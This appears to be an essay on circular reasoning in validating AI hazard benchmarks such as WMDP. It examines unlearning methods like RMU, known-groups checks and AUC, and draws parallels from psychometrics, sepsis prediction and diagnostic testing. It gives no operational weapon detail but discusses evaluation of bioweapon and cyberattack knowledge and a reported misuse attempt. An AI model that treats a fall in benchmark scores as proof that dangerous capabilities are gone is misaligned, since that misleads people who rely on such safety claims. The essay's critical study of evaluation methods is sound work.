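# Circular group definitions in validating AI hazard benchmarks

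## Why hazard benchmarks are checked against known groups

A hazard benchmark is a set of test items that researchers use to estimate an AI model's dangerous knowledge or skill. The items may be virology exam questions or tasks in which a model has to find a flaw in software. Developers and governments use the scores to judge how much a model could help someone build a weapon, so it matters whether the scores reflect that ability. Researchers often test this with a known-groups check, in which they take models or people already believed to differ in the dangerous knowledge and see whether the benchmark gives them different scores. The check depends on that belief being correct. If researchers used the benchmark itself to assign the groups, the group definition is circular, and the check can succeed whatever the benchmark measures.

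### Why real attacks cannot serve as the yardstick

The most direct test of a hazard benchmark would compare its scores with real harm. If the benchmark works, high-scoring models should be involved in more successful attacks than low-scoring ones, but there is no record of such attacks to check this against. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay on how to weigh evidence about AI and biological weapons, ranks AI-enabled incidents and near misses as the strongest evidence and expresses the hope that it never becomes available. Even an incident might not settle much. The first offenders would probably be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would have to show that the model's help was decisive. The inquiries into the American anthrax letters of 2001 and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years even without that question to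 answer.

Attempts at misuse do come to light. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). But when an attempt is blocked, nobody can say whether the model's help would have been enough, so there is no outcome to compare a benchmark score with.

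For the most dangerous tasks, producing the outcome under controlled conditions to check a benchmark would mean making the thing researchers want to prevent. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that has AI agents propose mutations, rules out laboratory validation for this reason. It compares the proposals with 187,695 existing laboratory measurements of mutations. This is a good solution where such measurements exist, but most hazardous knowledge has no record of past results.

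Uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with an AI model than without one. SecureBio considers them the most convincing evidence short of real incidents. But it estimates that a study large enough to reliably detect an effect costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. It considers only one laboratory trial so far to have been that large. Developers may also have released a new generation of models by the time a trial's results are available.

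### The churchgoers

Psychologists faced the same difficulty earlier with tests of anxiety and intelligence, which have no single outcome that everyone accepts as a measure to check them against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the standard account of how to validate a test. Where an agreed criterion exists, the tester computes the correlation between the test and the criterion. Where no criterion is fully adequate, the tester has to ask what quality accounts for the scores and gather several kinds of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl called this construct validation, where "construct" means the postulated quality, and listed comparing groups as one of its methods.

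Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale that measures attitude toward the church. L. L. Thurstone and E. J. Chave, who made the scale, compared the scores of church members with those of people who did not go to church. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, since a person may attend out of habit and dislike the institution, or admire it and stay home. But anyone who understands what "a favorable attitude toward the church" means will expect churchgoers to have more of it on average. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that finding no difference "would have seriously challenged the test".

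In the original study, *The Measurement of Attitude*, Thurstone and Chave grouped students by whether they said they attended church frequently and whether they said they were active members. These two questions were on the first page of the form, separate from the scale's own statements. If a student answered yes to either, the odds were nearly ten to one that the student scored in the favorable half of the scale. However, a considerable number of students in the unfavorable half also reported frequent attendance and active membership.

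This is a real test because one can learn whether a student goes to church without scoring the scale, and because the comparison could have gone against the scale. The independence was not perfect, though. Students reported their own attendance on the same form, so those who wanted to look pious could have distorted both that answer and their answers on the scale. A fully independent criterion is evidence of group membership that was obtained without the test and does not share its sources of error. The churchgoing question meets the first condition better than the second.

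The exceptions do not discredit the scale. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse correspondence between scores and group labels, and thought that too close a match would count against a test. Intelligence tests start from items that older children answer better than younger ones, yet an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect, since it would seem to measure little besides age. Similarly, a hazard benchmark that separates two groups perfectly may be measuring whatever defines the groups instead of the knowledge that is supposed to differ between them.

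A good result also has limits as evidence. Martin Bland, a medical statistician, discusses a quality-of-life questionnaire that separated people with heart failure from people without it. He explains that this is evidence of construct validity, not criterion validity, because the questionnaire measures quality of life rather than the degree of heart disease. Similarly, a hazard benchmark that separates experts from novices behaves as a measure of hazardous knowledge should, but a score of 70% is still not a probability of an attack.

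### WMDP, and what it means to unlearn

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) shows the problem of circular groups clearly because it has two declared roles, measuring hazardous knowledge in language models and testing methods that remove such knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question offers four answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right.

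Those figures come from the version in the ICML 2024 proceedings, which calls the accompanying removal method RMU. An earlier preprint has 4,157 questions and calls the method CUT. RMU is a simpler version of CUT that performs similarly, and the shorter question set replaced the longer one, so "WMDP" and "RMU" now mean the conference versions. The maintainers explained why they shortened the set in April 2024 on the project's code page, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. They had dropped some cybersecurity questions for being too long and some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", meaning those questions did not seem hazardous enough to include.

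The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge only by proxy, as its name indicates. Specialists wrote the questions from threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might proceed, but avoided the most dangerous information because publishing it would help attackers. They asked instead about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or forms part of that information. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

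Hazard benchmarks have since moved beyond multiple choice. The design principles in *ABC-Bench* (2026), for instance, include testing models as agents with access to tools, on tasks that correspond to steps in a pathway to harm. A newer format makes some misreadings of the score less likely, but benchmark makers still have to show that the score measures what they intend.

Unlearning, WMDP's second role, removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. It requires a forget set, which is material whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is material whose influence should stay. For RMU, the biology forget set consists of scientific papers on hazardous topics, and the retain set is general text from Wikipedia.

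RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes text. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The forget term is the average squared distance between the model's activations on the forget set, at one chosen layer, and a fixed random vector scaled up by a constant. Reducing it pushes those activations toward a large, meaningless value that is hard for later layers to process. The retain term is the average squared distance between the new model's activations and the original model's on the retain set. Reducing it keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. The weight α sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term.

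Li and colleagues applied RMU to three openly available models and reported these accuracies. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

### Measuring separation with AUC

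For a known-groups check, the table has six models, three originals and three unlearned versions. A common measure of how well a test separates two such groups is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a random member of the high group outscores a random member of the low group, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Three original models and three unlearned models make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. On WMDP biology the lowest original score is 63.7% and the highest unlearned score is 34.0%, so the original model scores higher in all nine pairs and the AUC is 9/9 = 1. If the unlearned Yi-34B had scored 70% instead of 30.7%, it would have scored above the original Zephyr-7B but below the other two originals, and the AUC would have been 8/9, or about 0.89.

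An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores separate the two groups of models no better than chance, whereas WMDP's chance level of 25% is the accuracy expected from a single model guessing on four-choice questions. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every original model had beaten every unlearned model by a single point. Six models is also a very small sample. If three of six models with different scores were labeled "high" at random and the rest "low", all three "high" models would outscore the others one time in twenty.

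### Two questions and one set of scores

Whether an AUC of 1 is an excellent known-groups result for WMDP depends on the evidence that the three unlearned models belong in the low group.

An engineer who uses a fall in WMDP score from 75.3% to 30.7% to judge whether a method removed hazardous knowledge assumes that the benchmark measures that knowledge. The engineer's conclusion is only as reliable as the benchmark. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also cautions that reduced benchmark scores do not demonstrate complete or robust removal of hazardous capabilities.

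To check whether a benchmark is valid, evaluators have to test it on models whose relevant properties they already know. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, states that a benchmark fails if a system that lacks the target mechanism can satisfy it. To apply that standard, evaluators need a system that lacks the mechanism, and they need evidence of this other than its score on the benchmark.

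Each question is legitimate on its own. The trouble starts when the same fall in scores has to answer both. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Before unlearning, a model answers about 75% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Afterward it answers about 31%.
2. A model that scores near 25% on WMDP lacks hazardous knowledge, and a model that scores far above 25% has it. **(This step fails.)**
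3. So the original model has hazardous knowledge and the unlearned model lacks it.
4. WMDP gives the original model a higher score than the unlearned one.
5. If a test separates models known to differ in hazardous knowledge, that is evidence that it measures hazardous knowledge.
6. So there is evidence that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge.

Step 2 may well be true, but it fails as a premise because it assumes the claim it is meant to support, that WMDP scores reveal hazardous knowledge. Step 4 only repeats step 1, so it doesn't test the benchmark, although it looks like an observation that does.

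Suppose WMDP were a bad hazard benchmark that measured only how easily a model can process technical prose about viruses. RMU would still lower the scores, because it scrambles the model's activations on such prose. The unlearned models would land in the low group because of their scores, and the AUC would again be 1. An invalid scale of attitude toward the church could have failed this check, because the students had already reported whether they went to church, so the groups did not depend on their scores.

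Li and colleagues support WMDP's validity with both the six-step argument and a check on 122 questions that they withheld from the public. The reasoning becomes circular when someone cites the drop in WMDP scores as proof that hazardous knowledge was removed, and then cites that removal as support for WMDP.

A defender of this circularity might reply that measurement often improves by revising the instrument and the concept it measures in turn, and Cronbach and Meehl describe a legitimate way for a test to become better than the criterion it started from. The thermometer started from people's sense of hot and cold, which is a poor criterion. The mercury column matched that sense, but observers also agreed better with one another when they used it, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually a theory of heat explained why the mercury rose. After that, nobody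 would correct a thermometer by touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale likewise began with schoolteachers' judgments and later took precedence over them.

Both histories, though, begin with a criterion that could have contradicted the instrument's results. If Binet's scores had not matched the teachers' judgments, people would have discarded his scale, as they had earlier measures. The six-step argument has no such independent criterion. A model whose developers had kept hazardous texts out of its training from the start could provide one, because its training history would put it in the low group whatever it scored.

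## Groups assigned by the benchmark score itself

Few evaluators have models whose training history determines which group they belong in. It is easier to label models that score below a cutoff, say 50% correct, "low" and the rest "high". Because the score alone then defines the groups, the known-groups check succeeds for any test, even one unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

### Why a cutoff guarantees an AUC of 1

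The proof is short. Call the cutoff c.

1. Every model in the high group scores c or more, and every model in the low group scores less than c.
2. So if we pick any model from the high group and any model from the low group, the first has the higher score. Ties cannot occur.
3. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the high-group model has the higher score, so it is 1.

The proof assumes only that at least one model falls on each side of the cutoff, so it holds whatever the questions are about. Moving the cutoff changes which models are in each group, but the AUC stays at 1.

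A hypothetical test asks 100 virology questions and ignores whether the answers are right. A model gets a point for each reply that is a single letter from A to D, and no point for a reply written as a sentence. Four models take the test, two of which their developers trained on virology papers. The developers of the other two kept such papers out of the training data.

| Model | Trained on virology papers | Score | Group with a cutoff of 50 |
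|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 96 | high |
| Q | yes | 22 | low |
| R | no | 88 | high |
| S | no | 41 | low |

With the cutoff groups, P and R both outscore Q and S, so the AUC is 4/4 = 1. If we group the models by training history instead, P outscores R and S but Q outscores neither, so the AUC is 2/4 = 0.5, no better than chance. Q scored below the cutoff because it tends to answer in sentences.

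Adding more models makes the circular result look stronger. Suppose an evaluator tests twenty models, all with different scores, and puts the ten highest scorers in one group and the ten lowest in the other. If the groups were assigned at random, every model in the high group would outscore every model in the low group only once in 184,756 times, so the separation would look highly significant in a statistical test. But assigning the groups by score guarantees this separation.

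Testing every model twice doesn't help much either. An evaluator could assign the groups from the first round of scores and compute the AUC from the second. The AUC could then be below 1, which makes the check look fair, but it measures whether the scores are repeatable. The formatting test would do very well, since a model that answers in sentences one day will probably do so the next.

Formatting habits do affect real multiple-choice results. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP's biology questions and gave them to unlearned models. Some of these models had gone through gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make a model less likely to produce the answers it should forget. They chose the fifth option very often, as a model would if it recognized that it didn't know the answer. But they kept choosing it when its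 text was replaced with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When the options were shuffled, models unlearned with NPO, a refinement of gradient ascent, chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. Both rates are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the models had been choosing the last position regardless of its content.

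### Success defined as a lower score

Unlearning researchers don't usually announce a cutoff, but with WMDP they generally use the score to judge whether a method has worked. Li and colleagues first describe the aim as making a model worse at answering questions about hazardous matters, such as synthesizing anthrax, while keeping it able to answer harmless ones, such as how to culture yeast. They then replace that aim with something measurable when they "operationalize this as reducing a model's QA accuracy on WMDP" while keeping up its performance on general tests.

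Their preprint uses this definition to compare CUT, the forerunner of RMU, with three existing methods on the model Zephyr-7B. After CUT, the model scored 29.3% on the biology questions and 57.0% on MMLU. After SCRUB, the best of the other three, it scored 45.2% and 53.7%. By the paper's definition, CUT was clearly the better method.

Later researchers adopted the definition. *LLM Unlearning With LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the makers of WMDP, treats accuracy closer to 0.25 as a sign of stronger unlearning. Its two methods each reduce biology accuracy from 0.64 to 0.26, compared with 0.27 for NPO and 0.29 for RMU. I would not read much into this order, even if WMDP is valid, because the score of a model that only guesses would typically vary by about one percentage point, or 13 of the 1,273 biology questions.

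Gu and colleagues also use WMDP accuracy to measure how well a model has forgotten, and they hope for a score near 25%. But they don't consider a low score sufficient, because a model can score low and still invent confident answers to open questions about the removed material.

A score is acceptable as a working definition of forgetting. Researchers have to decide what counts as forgetting before they can compare methods, and a shared score lets others repeat the comparison. It supports only the narrow conclusion that CUT lowers WMDP scores more than SCRUB does, with a smaller drop in MMLU scores, which is true whatever WMDP measures.

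Li, Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues assume that WMDP is valid and use it to judge methods. They don't cite the fall in scores as evidence of its validity, which would repeat the six-step argument. WMDP's developers use the 122 withheld questions to check whether the benchmark is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The six-step argument is therefore better read as a mistake that the developers' definition makes easy than as their own case for the benchmark.

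Li, Wang and colleagues also give two examples of how much a success score can differ from actual forgetting. Both come from TOFU, a benchmark on which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. After gradient ascent, a model answered a question about the jobs of one author's parents by repeating the word "always", and it scored a perfect zero on all three of their measures of remembered content. The second example is a question about which language another author writes in. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered that she mainly writes in English. The three measures fell from 0.98, 1.00 and 0.63 to 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34, even though the model still stated the fact it was supposed to forget.

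The first failure carries over directly to WMDP, but the second doesn't, because accuracy there doesn't depend on how a model words its answer. Li and colleagues take the model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability, so even a model that can write only gibberish gets a score, probably about 25%. That model would fully meet the forgetting half of the definition, and only the general tests would show that it was broken.

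### What a fall in scores is worth as evidence

An invented example can show how a fall in scores should change an evaluator's beliefs. She is unsure whether a test is valid (measures hazardous knowledge) and whether an unlearning method works (removes that knowledge). She gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent. She then applies the method to a model and looks at the score.

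If the test is valid, the score falls with probability 0.95 when the method works and 0.05 when it fails. If the test is invalid, the score falls with probability 0.8 whether or not the method works, because the method disturbs how the model handles technical text.

The 0.8 figure is hypothetical, but the effect it illustrates does occur. Li and colleagues found that CUT greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory knowledge that a model ought to keep. A test containing only those questions would also have separated the original models from the unlearned ones, without measuring especially hazardous knowledge.

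There are four possible cases, each with a starting probability of 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each case is its starting probability times the probability of a fall in that case, divided by the total for all four cases, which is 0.65.

| Test | Method | Probability of a fall | Multiplied by 0.25 | Probability after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | works | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.365 |
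| valid | fails | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.019 |
| invalid | works | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 0.308 |
| invalid | fails | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 0.308 |

The probability that the test is valid is now (0.2375 + 0.0125) / 0.65 = 0.385, down from 0.5. The fall in the score has made the evaluator less confident in the test because an invalid test's score falls 80% of the time, while a valid test's score falls only half the time, since the method works only half the time.

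The same fall is evidence for the method, raising the probability that it works from 0.5 to 0.673. The probability that the test is valid and the method works also rises, from 0.25 to 0.365. I suspect the circular argument is persuasive partly because this joint probability rises, even though the test itself has become less credible.

If the evaluator already knew, from evidence independent of the test, that the method works, only the first and third rows would remain. The probability that the test is valid would then be 0.2375 / (0.2375 + 0.2000) = 0.543, so the fall would be slight evidence in the test's favor.

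Someone who reasons in a circle also arrives at 0.543, but without the independent evidence. He concludes from the fall in the score that the method works, then treats that conclusion as if he had known it beforehand and uses the same fall to support the test. His figure should still be 0.385, because he has counted one observation twice.

Even the legitimate gain, from 0.5 to 0.543, is small, because an invalid test's score would probably have fallen too. If the chance of that were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same independent knowledge would raise the probability of validity to about 0.905. Evaluators can find out how easily scores fall for the wrong reason with a negative control, a model altered just as much but that keeps the hazardous knowledge. Independent knowledge also makes it possible for the test to fail. With the original numbers, if the method is known to work but the score stays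 up, the probability of validity drops to 0.2.

In another variation, an engineer repeats the unlearning run until the score falls, then reports only the fall. Given enough runs, he will get a fall whether or not the test is valid, so the evaluator learns nothing from the report and her probability that the test is valid stays at 0.5. He left out the number of unsuccessful runs, which would have been informative.

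These results depend on the numbers chosen. If an invalid test's score fell with probability 0.3, a fall would raise the probability of validity to 0.625, even without independent knowledge of the method. A fall in scores can therefore be evidence that a benchmark is valid. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the scores would be to fall if the benchmark were invalid, and the evaluator cannot learn that from the fall.

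### Machine learning with the answer among the inputs

The same circularity occurs in machine learning when researchers compute the correct answers from certain measurements and then have a program predict the answers from those same measurements. Riezler and Hagmann call such measurements circular features in their teaching slides on validity. A program given these features will learn only the rule used to compute the answers.

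Their medical example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Under the current consensus definition, a patient has sepsis when an infection raises the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, by at least two points. The liver's part of that score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A level up to 1.2 milligrams per deciliter gives 0 points, above 1.2 and up to 1.9 gives 1 point, and so on up to 4 points for a level above 11.9. A program that predicts the liver score from the bilirubin level will be almost perfect, but doctors wrote the thresholds and already know them. The program is also of little use when nobody has measured a patient's bilirubin.

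Riezler and Hagmann cite a review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis, 21 of which took their labels from fixed rules of this sort. Whether those studies are circular also depends on which measurements the programs received. A study that forecasts a future diagnosis can still be circular, because today's bilirubin level is a good guide to tomorrow's.

In their view, accurate predictions on new data are therefore not enough to establish validity. They also require that the measurement not be circular, a condition they take from work by Balzer and Brendel (2019) in the philosophy of science. To detect circular features, they propose trying to reproduce a program's predictions with a simple statistical model that uses only the suspect features. If the model reproduces the predictions almost perfectly, and no other feature contributes anything once the suspect ones are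 included, the program has probably just learned the rule.

They tried this on a program that searches for earlier patents relevant to a new one. The relevance labels came from citations. Patents in the same family counted as most relevant, followed by those cited by the patent examiner and then those cited by the inventor. By their measure of fit, three features recording these relationships accounted for 100% of the program's predictions, and two features comparing the patents' texts added nothing.

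A known-groups check can be tested for circularity in a similar way, by asking whether the benchmark scores reproduce every group label and whether any other fact about the models would have changed a label. Reproducing every label isn't enough to show circularity, because an excellent benchmark would also reproduce labels that came from an independent criterion. Riezler and Hagmann's method assumes that the investigator knows the rule behind the labels, and an investigator examining a known-groups check also has to find out how the evaluator assigned them.

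### Tests that help to decide who is ill

Medical statisticians call it incorporation bias when a test forms part of its own reference diagnosis. A new diagnostic test is normally judged by its agreement with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease. The test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration defines a reference standard as one that does not take the new test's result into account. It warns that a comparison procedure that includes the new test will probably be biased in that test's favor.

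An extreme case shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose 100 healthy people all correctly test negative by culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a sample. The "new test" is a coin flip, and it comes up positive for 50 of them. If the study counts a person as infected when either test is positive, it classes those 50 as infected and the other 50 as uninfected. The coin flip then has a measured sensitivity and specificity of 100% because, as in the cutoff proof, the results of the test being evaluated alone determine who is in each group.

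Real studies usually combine several tests, so the bias is weaker. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* systematically reviews how well genetic tests for chlamydia and gonorrhea work on vaginal swabs. In one included study, researchers ran four such tests on urine and vaginal samples and counted a woman as infected if at least two of the tests were positive for any type of sample. The vaginal swabs being evaluated therefore helped determine who was counted as infected. A swab result could still disagree with the final diagnosis, so the comparison had some value, but each positive swab made agreement more likely.

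### Retesting only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis is a subtler version of the same mistake, and for a while it had serious defenders. When genetic tests for chlamydia appeared, the usual reference was culture, which misses some infections, so a better test that detected them would appear to be wrong. Researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the two tests disagreed, and corrected the reference where the third test agreed with the genetic test.

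The FDA guidance gives an example with 220 people. The new test and an imperfect reference are both positive for 40 people and both negative for 171, so they agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. The other nine get a further test, which in this example is always right. It agrees with the new test in eight cases and with the reference in one. Correcting the reference results for those eight people raises agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. The revised table implies that the new test's sensitivity is 45/46, or 97.8%.

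The new test's true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%. Six infected people tested negative on both the new test and the old reference, and one healthy person tested positive on both. Nobody retested these seven because the two tests agreed about them. Since this kind of correction changes only cases where the tests disagree, apparent agreement can only stay the same or rise. According to the guidance, settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it too. About half of the nine disagreements here would then match the new test's result, and agreement would rise to about 98%.

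*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* reports a real case. After the researchers resolved the disagreements for their own genetic test, its sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. The share of positive results that counted as correct rose from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of this improvement may be genuine, since the original reference could have been wrong, but the procedure would have tended to produce an improvement even if the reference had been right.

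*The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) argued that discrepant analysis inflates estimates of sensitivity and specificity even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements, and that nobody should use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. Defenders of the technique replied that the alternative is biased too. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared discrepant analysis with relying on culture alone under conditions suited to chlamydia testing. They found that discrepant analysis caused only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than the bias from culture alone. Its sensitivity estimates were less dependable because their accuracy depended critically on culture's false-positive rate.

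I think the defenders were right that leaving the reference uncorrected doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) showed that the resolved estimates are always higher than the original ones, but that either can be closer to the truth. Its invented example has 3,000 samples and an original sensitivity estimate of 90.0%. If we correct the disagreements in it by the rule from the FDA's example, the two examples differ on whether the original or the resolved estimate is closer to the truth.

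| Estimate of sensitivity | FDA's example | Hawkins and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Against the imperfect reference | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| After resolving the disagreements | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| True value | 86.3% | 95.6% |

Discrepant analysis makes the error much larger in the FDA's example but cuts it from 5.6 points to 3 in the other. But a researcher who has retested only the disagreements can't tell whether the method increased or reduced her error, because that depends on how often both tests are wrong together, and she has no data on that.

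Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend retesting some of the cases on which the tests agree. In their example, researchers use a perfect test on 200 random samples from each of the four combinations of results, 800 in all, and weight the findings by how common each combination is. This gives an estimate of 95.6% without assuming that the tests are right whenever they agree. Comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would require about 1,450 samples for the same precision.

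Most later opinion opposes discrepant analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against it because of the bias. Researchers still investigate disagreements, which is harmless if they keep the original figures. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, the investigators ran further tests on the disputed samples and published the results, but did not use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

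An evaluator of hazard benchmarks could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose she groups models by training history, and one model from the low group gets a high WMDP score. She finds virology papers in its training data that the developers had failed to filter out, and moves the model to the high group. The correction may well be right. But if she doesn't give the same scrutiny to models that scored as she expected, her groups will increasingly match the benchmark's ranking, and the AUC will rise with every correction. To avoid this, she would have to examine a random sample of the models that scored as expected just as closely, and also report the AUC for the original groups.

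## Groups built from the benchmark's sources, questions or tuning runs

An evaluator can avoid cutoffs and one-sided corrections and still end up with groups that depend on the benchmark. For example, she might put a model in the low group because someone has run an unlearning method on it, whatever it scores afterward. If the people who ran the method took the forget set (the material the model should forget) from the benchmark's source papers or questions, or chose the method's settings by benchmark scores, the low group depends on the benchmark. A check with such groups can fail, unlike one based on a cutoff, but it is more likely to succeed than a check with independent groups.

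### The same papers behind the questions and the forget set

WMDP's biology forget set consists of biomedical papers from PubMed that Li and colleagues had used to write the biology questions. They chose material that approximates the knowledge WMDP tests, but left out the questions themselves because they were looking for methods that can remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using only a limited sample of it.

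This is a reasonable way to test unlearning methods, but it weakens a check of the benchmark. Suppose the question writers had mistakenly chosen papers about viruses that infect only tomato plants. The questions and the forget set would then both be about tomato viruses. RMU would scramble the model's activations on that subject, the scores would fall toward 25%, and the AUC could well be 1, even though the benchmark contained nothing about weapons. The comparison could not reveal the mistake because the same choice of papers shaped both the groups and the test.

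The result was not guaranteed, though. The three older methods that Li and colleagues compared with CUT also used their forget material, but left Zephyr-7B with biology scores between 45% and 60%. A large fall therefore shows that a method strongly affected what the papers and questions have in common, but not that the papers were the right ones.

The forget set for cybersecurity is less closely tied to the questions. It covers the same topics, but the questions did not come from it. Li and colleagues built it by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for passages containing phrases such as "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and they kept those that scored 9 or more.

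### Counting shared words

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the two forget sets match the questions. SHRED is an unlearning method that targets the least predictable words in each forget document, since those tend to carry the document's facts. It therefore has few relevant words to target if the documents don't contain the facts the questions ask about.

In an appendix to their May 2026 paper, they took the correct answer to each question, kept the words of at least seven characters, and dropped common function words. They then searched the whole forget set for any of the remaining words. They did the same with the words of the questions.

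| WMDP subject | Questions | Answer keyword in forget set | Question keyword in forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 46.1% | 99.9% |

The last column is of little use because almost any technical question shares a long word with a large technical collection. The answer column is more informative but has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity questions with a matching answer and found that only one match was real.

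The real one concerned Empire, a tool for controlling computers after a break-in. A forget document showed how to set up one kind of connection in Empire, and the question was about another kind that uses the same command. A model could work out the answer from the pattern in the document, but even here the document did not state the answer.

The other four matches were accidental. A question about Windows passwords matched on "special" because a document about Android graphics memory contained the word "specially". "Address" referred to a location in a program's memory in one place and to a network device in the other. "Downloads" matched the web addresses of router software. "Checksum" matched an error message, although the question was about what a particular program would print.

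From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set could have taught a model the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of 46.1% is 9.2%, slightly below their range, and five questions are too few to estimate the true share of real matches precisely. If the five were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 0.5% to 72%, which corresponds to 0.2% to 33% of all cybersecurity questions. But Hu and colleagues took the first five matches in order, so the sample was not random.

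The method can also miss real overlap. An answer that is just a short abbreviation or a number has no seven-character word to search for, and a document may teach an answer in different words. So the 46.1% is not a strict upper limit, although Hu and colleagues treat it as one.

They did not inspect any biology matches, so nobody knows how many of the 92.9% are also accidental. However, Li and colleagues report that they used the same biology papers for both purposes, which supports strong overlap without relying on word counts.

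### A large fall with little overlap

Weak overlap between the forget set and the questions may help a known-groups check, since it makes the groups more independent of the questions. But it also creates a problem, because if the forget set contains few of the answers, removing only its contents would lower the score only a little. SHRED lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by about 3 to 5 points. A method that lowers it by 15 or 20 points must have done more than remove the forget set's contents.

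The method may have generalized from a sample of hazardous knowledge and removed the whole field, as Li and colleagues intended, or it may have disrupted the model's handling of anything that looks like computer security. Hu and colleagues point out that either can cause a larger drop, and they suspect that RMU's larger effect is partly due to disruption.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall of this size from GUARD-IT, a method that removes nothing and leaves the model's weights unchanged. GUARD-IT compares each question with clusters of material the model is meant to forget. If the question is similar enough to a cluster, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations away from that material. Otherwise the model runs normally. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the MMLU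 score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the forgotten content stays in the model and that anyone who can remove the added component gets the original back. Whether this model belongs in the low group therefore depends on who is using it. Some of the knowledge may be out of reach for a customer who can use the model only through GUARD-IT, but someone who holds the weights can still get all of it. A rule that puts every "unlearned" model in the low group doesn't account for this difference.

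The nearly unchanged MMLU score doesn't rule out disruption either, because an average over 57 subjects can hide large drops in a few of them. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy by only 1.5 points, but accuracy fell much more in subjects near the target, from 52.4% to 22.9% in virology (slightly worse than guessing) and from 63% to 50% in computer security.

Hu and colleagues think WMDP's cybersecurity questions measure general ability in the field rather than memory of particular documents, and they don't conclude that the benchmark is invalid. General ability is arguably what a hazard benchmark should measure. However, they say WMDP assumes that models learned the tested knowledge from the forget set, which goes further than Li and colleagues' description of the set as an approximation. The weak overlap is mainly a problem for the group label. If the forget set doesn't cover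 what the questions test, running an unlearning method with it is poor evidence that the model lost the tested ability.

### Training a model to fail the questions

Some researchers use the benchmark's questions as the forget set. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, February 2026) uses WMDP's biology questions both as the forget set and to measure forgetting, by the model's accuracy on them.

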